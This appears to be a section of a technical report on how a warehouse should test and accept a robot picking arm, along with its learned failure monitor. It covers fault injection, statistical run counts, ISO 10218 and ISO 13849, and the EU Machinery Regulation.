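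The largest body of evidence comes from Robin, an Amazon robot arm that lifts parcels from a pile with suction cups. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained on about 395,000 recorded picks to predict whether a proposed pick would succeed. The strongest predictors included the parcel's height, how flat its surface was and how many suction cups would touch it. Robin ranks the possible picks by their predicted chance of success and carries out the highest-ranked one its arm can reach without a collision.

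In a production test with about 1.16 million picks for each method, the best version of the learned ranking succeeded in 93.73% of picks. A simple rule that favoured the centre of a parcel succeeded in 92.28%, according to BTW Media's analysis. The learned ranking reduced failures by nearly a fifth. With samples this large, chance is unlikely to explain the difference, so the score must contain information about failure that the simple rule lacks.

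But deciding when to call a person requires accurate probabilities, while choosing the best available pick only requires scores in the right order. Robin's training data would distort the probabilities, because Li and colleagues deliberately included extra failures, bringing failures to 15% of the recorded picks. If 5% of picks failed in normal operation, a model trained on this data could score a pick at about 18% when its true chance of failure was 6%. An arm that called for help whenever the score exceeded 6% would then make far too many calls unless engineers corrected the scores.

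Vulcan Stow's newer software estimates how likely each possible stow is to succeed and how long it will take, then uses both estimates to choose one. In a test that assigned pods at random, this raised the rate from about 308 items an hour to 326. Up to 5% of the time, the software relaxes its safety margins or randomly chooses a way to make room, so that its training data includes risky attempts it would normally avoid.

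No comparable field results are public for the uncertainty signals of a robot foundation model. The detection rates for monitors such as VLA-TuG come from laboratories and simulations. A company could produce field results by ignoring the alarms on a few randomly chosen tasks where a failure would do little harm, as suggested for recalibrating the picking arm.

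## Testing the whole arrangement before use

Whoever decides whether the warehouse's picking arm may start work should have test results for the whole arrangement, not just the monitor, because a correct alarm achieves nothing if the brakes act late or nobody answers the call. The tests can run in four stages, from the cheapest to the most realistic: replay recorded failures, inject faults, run the monitor silently, and finally let it interrupt the arm.

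### What to record

| Measure | What the tester records | Best stage to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed failures | Failed picks without an alarm in time, sorted by kind of failure | Replay and silent running |
| False alarms | Alarms on picks that go on to succeed | Replay and silent running |
| Warning time | Time from the alarm to the last moment when the fallback can still work | Replay, fault tests and silent running |
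| Outcome after fallback | Where the item, the jars and the arm end up | Fault tests and running with authority |
| Lost work | Minutes spent stopped, unfinished picks and items left for a person | Fault tests and running with authority |

Testers should count late alarms separately. Barak Or's *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) proposes measuring both the share of unsafe actions that a monitor interrupts and the share it interrupts before the robot is committed to them. Suppose the monitor flags 27 of the arm's 30 failing picks in a shift, but only 21 early enough to help. The first rate is 90% and the second is 70%. At the costs used earlier, the six late alarms raise the cost of the shift from about 300 dollars to about 540, so the acceptance decision should depend on the second rate.

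Another of Or's measures is the average amount by which actions still exceed a limit after the monitor has intervened. An average can hide a serious case. If the gripper goes 5 cm past its limit in one pick out of 1,000 and stays within it in the rest, the average is only 0.05 mm, so the tester should also record the worst case.

### Replay recorded failures

The tester feeds recorded camera images, joint readings and planned actions through the monitor at their original speed, and notes when each alarm goes off. This takes hours instead of weeks, without breaking anything. The developers must not have used these recordings to train the monitor or set its threshold.

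If a monitor reads the WAM's internal features, the tester has to run the recorded images through the current version of the WAM to get those features. The recorded actions still come from the earlier version, so the new version may fail in ways that no recording shows.

Replay also cannot show what happens after an alarm. A monitor that misses too much in replay can be rejected on that basis, but a good replay result is a poor reason to accept one.

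### Inject faults

Next, the tester causes trouble on purpose, with plastic jars weighted like the glass ones and nobody within reach of the arm.

| Fault | How to cause it | Acceptable response |
|---|---|---|
| Less friction | Wrap familiar cartons in slick plastic | Notice the slip and lower the item |
| More weight | Fill a familiar carton with sand | Put it down before the grip fails |
| Delayed camera | Hold images back by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 seconds | Slow down, then stop when the images are too old |
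| Blocked view | Cover each camera in turn, then all of them | Stay away from the jars |
| Lost network | Drop some messages, then cut the connection during a call | Take the default action without a reply |
| Crashed monitor | End its process in the middle of a pick | Stop, because nothing is checking the WAM |

The arm's speed and clearance limits determine how large a fault it should tolerate. Beside the jars it moves at up to 7 cm/s with 1 cm of clearance, so it can cross that gap in 0.14 seconds. A camera delay of 0.2 seconds is therefore too long if the arm relies on the camera to see that a jar has moved. *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics* (Ando) suggests giving each proposed action an expiry time, with 500 milliseconds as an example. This arm could move 3.5 cm in that time. Each of its action chunks lasts 3.2 seconds, so the software would have to renew permission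 several times per chunk as new images arrive.

Blocking a camera's view tests for common-mode failures. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* gives the example of a pallet that blocks the one camera view that both the model and its safety layer rely on. The tester should therefore cover the cameras that the WAM and the monitor share and leave the others clear.

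The tester also needs to introduce faults that affect the fallback, for example by filling the reject tray, putting a box in the arm's way as it retreats, or loading the computer so heavily that the backup controller starts late. Late starts caused all 34 crashes in the SOTER drone simulation.

Testing each of six faults 30 times in each of three places (over the bin, on the way to the shelf and beside the jars) takes 540 runs, or just over half a shift. The test should also include harmless changes, such as shadows and new labels, because a monitor could pass every fault test by stopping whenever anything changes. The tester should report injected failures separately from natural ones, which FoMo-FD caught less often.

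### Run the monitor silently

In the third stage the arm does its normal work while the monitor only records its alarms. The speed limits, brakes and sensors that protect people stay active. Because the WAM finishes every pick, the tester learns whether each alarm was right. The tester can use the same recordings to run Wang's AUC test and check the threshold.

During testing, the monitor should run on the computer it will use in service. A silent monitor on a faster machine would give warning times that the monitor in service can't match.

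One shift is enough to measure the false alarm rate fairly well. If 49 of 970 good picks set off an alarm, the rate is 5%, give or take about 1.4 points. The miss rate is much harder to measure because the shift includes only 30 failures. If the monitor misses three of them, the observed miss rate is 10%, but the true rate could be as high as 24%. After ten shifts with the same results, that upper limit would fall to about 13%.

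Silent running costs about $900 more per shift than running with a working monitor, because the arm completes failing picks that a person could have saved. Using plastic jars removes part of that cost.

### Let the monitor interrupt

The last stage tests whether the interruptions help. The monitor should first be allowed to interrupt the robot while it works over the bin, then while it works beside plastic jars, and beside glass only after both have gone well.

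The tester can choose at random which picks the monitor may interrupt. Over two shifts, that gives about 1,000 picks with active alarms and 1,000 with silent ones. If the arrangement works as planned, there will be about 30 failures with silent alarms and four with active ones, a clear difference. A difference between 30 and 20 could be due to chance, and the tester would need more shifts.

This stage also shows how much work the arm loses. If the arm stood still for 30 seconds at each of its 76 calls, it would lose 38 minutes, or 8% of the shift, not counting the wait for an operator. Unfinished picks should count against the system even when nothing breaks, because otherwise an arm that skipped every difficult item would get an excellent score.

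### How many runs are enough

Suppose an arm fails with probability p on each run. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system completes every test run without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 9.5% after 30 runs, 1% after 300, and 0.1% after 3,000. The same bound applies to a monitor's misses, so a monitor that has caught 30 failures out of 30 may still miss nearly one in ten.

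Suppose the warehouse requires fewer than one knocked jar in 1,000 placements beside the glass. To show that it meets this limit, the arm needs to make about 3,000 such placements without knocking a jar. At 100 a shift in normal work, that would take 30 shifts. A dedicated test beside plastic jars, at 1,000 placements a shift, would take three.

Requiring zero knocks in a test is harsh, because even a good arm can knock a jar by chance. The table shows three tests that would each establish a knock rate below one in 1,000, and how often an arm that knocks a jar once in 3,000 placements would pass each one.

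| Knocked jars allowed | Placements needed | Chance that the good arm passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 37% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 53% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 65% |

The warehouse must choose one of these tests before testing starts. An arm that knocks a jar once in 1,000 placements on average has a 5% chance of passing any one of them, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A supplier should therefore report every attempt, including any it abandoned.

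The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the real work. A tester who places the same carton 3,000 times in one afternoon learns little about how the system will handle pouches, or how it will work on another day when the lens is dirty. They should spread the runs over different items, days and arms.

### Why a change reopens the question

Test results apply to the combination that was tested. Updating the WAM changes its internal features, so a threshold on those features may no longer mean the same thing. Changes at the site can have a similar effect. Stanford Law School recommends retesting after each material change and documenting the decision that the system is still within its approved conditions.

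The braking proof still holds after a model update as long as the arm, its brakes, its load and the map of the jars stay the same, but the monitor's miss rate and the 3,000 clean placements depend on the WAM. If the supplier updates the model every month, repeating the placements would take three shifts a month. The warehouse would do better to accept fewer updates and to replay the old failures before repeating the placements, so that it can reject a bad update within hours.

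The law defines change more narrowly. The EU's Machinery Regulation, in the text published by the Council of the EU (2023), defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that alter the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. Updates planned by the manufacturer and new kinds of packaging do not count, although either could make the monitor useless, so the warehouse needs its own rule for when to test again.

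### What present rules require

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and ISO (2025) published its current edition in February 2025. Part 2 covers the complete application, which here includes the gripper, the shelf and any fencing. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* explains that the new edition states requirements that the old one only implied. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly.

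Another standard, ISO 13849, grades such control systems from performance level a to e by their probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Level a, the lowest, requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours. The previous edition of ISO 10218 required level d by default, which means fewer than one per million hours.

Showing level d by testing alone is impractical because, by the rule above, it would take three million hours without a dangerous failure, or 342 years for one arm running day and night. Engineers instead calculate the level from component failure rates, the amount of duplication and the system's self-checks, and they add measures against design errors. This works for a relay or a safety-rated laser scanner. But a learned monitor can miss a failure while every component is working as designed, and parts catalogues don't list a rate for such misses.

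A monitor that misses three failing picks in an eight-hour shift misses one about every 2.7 hours. Most of those misses would injure nobody, so the comparison with level a is rough, but the gap is very large.

Robots that balance have no finished standard of their own. ISO 25785-1 will cover industrial robots that may become unstable without power, and ISO listed it as a committee draft in June 2026. DIN, the German standards institute, began a project in March 2026 to adopt it as a European and German standard. The standard will not apply to humanoids in homes or to the picking arm, which is bolted to the floor.

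The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work. It defines a safety function as one that eliminates or reduces a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. This definition does not exclude a learned monitor. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that the regulation has a category for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and that an independent body must assess them.

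It is less clear whether that category covers a monitor whose network stops learning before delivery. The regulation exempts software that cannot learn or evolve and only carries out programmed functions, but that doesn't describe a trained network well either. A monitor that adjusts its own threshold during use is closer to "self-evolving". If the arm's safety depends on either kind of monitor, the warehouse should ask the supplier for an independent assessment.

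Machinery was also due to come directly under the high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act until July 2026, when the EU moved those requirements into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has to write them, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation has no harmonised standards for AI yet, but manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards once they are available, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). In the meantime, the regulation's general safety requirements apply. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and to take the state of science into account.

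Two trade union officials, Ståhl and Romani (2026), object to this arrangement in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, arguing that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person, with no record of why. Their concern about the gap is fair, but there would be a gap until 2 August 2028 even if the rules had not been moved, because the same amendment postponed the AI Act's own rules for high-risk products to that date.

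### Whether a learned monitor deserves safety credit

Safety credit is the reduction in risk that a risk assessment attributes to a safeguard. If the monitor gets no credit, the arm has to be safe enough for people without it, and the monitor only saves money. If it does get credit, the warehouse may be able to do without a fence or let the arm move faster.

One view is that only conventional devices such as brakes, scanners and speed limits should get credit for safety. Ando's design fits this view because, as in Simplex, the model only proposes actions, and the controllers on the robot have final authority to stop it. Engineers can calculate how reliable those controllers are, and the result stays the same when the model is updated.

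The other view is that learned monitors should get limited credit for hazards that conventional devices cannot sense. A laser scanner can detect a leg but not a bottle slipping out of the gripper above someone's foot. In a related example from Or, a warehouse robot plans a shortcut from an outdated map, and its controller may accept the command because it trusts the same map. If a learned monitor is the only safeguard that can detect a hazard, a manufacturer that gets no credit for it may leave it out.

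IEC 61511, a safety standard used in chemical plants, is a precedent for giving a monitor limited credit. It lets engineers assume that an ordinary control system reduces a risk by a factor of ten at most, if the system is independent of whatever caused the danger. If a learned monitor has caught 30 out of 30 relevant failures in time, that is just enough evidence for a factor of ten. Its developers would also have to show that it doesn't fail on the same scenes as the model it monitors.

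It is reasonable to give the monitor limited credit for reducing a real hazard when nothing else can, but this should be rare. For the picking arm, a simpler safeguard is nearly always available, such as a raised lip on the shelf to stop bottles from rolling into the aisle, or a barrier to keep feet out from under the gripper. The warehouse should use the monitor to save jars and staff time, and give it no credit for protecting people. It should also watch for workers who rely on the monitor anyway, for example by reaching under the arm because it has always stopped before.

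### Acceptance checklist for the picking robot

The warehouse should refuse the system, or restrict it to work over the bin, unless the answer to every question is yes.

1. Do the speed limits, brakes and sensors that protect people still work with the WAM and the monitor switched off, and has the supplier documented their performance levels?
2. Did the warehouse fix the pass marks before the tests, and has it seen the results of every attempt?
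3. Did the monitor catch at least 30 out of 30 jar contacts in replay or silent running, early enough for the arm to stop?
4. Did the complete system make 3,000 varied placements beside plastic jars without knocking one, or pass one of the longer tests chosen in advance?
5. Did false alarms stay at or below 5% of good picks, with a separate figure for pouches and other difficult items?
6. Did every injected fault end in an acceptable state, including a lost network, a crashed monitor and a full reject tray?
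7. Did active alarms lower the total cost of a shift, after counting calls, spoiled picks and time spent stalled?
8. Can an engineer reconstruct any missed failure from the log, including the images, the software versions, the proposed action, the monitor's score and the response?
9. Has the warehouse named a person who can stop the arm and who decides which tests to repeat after a change?
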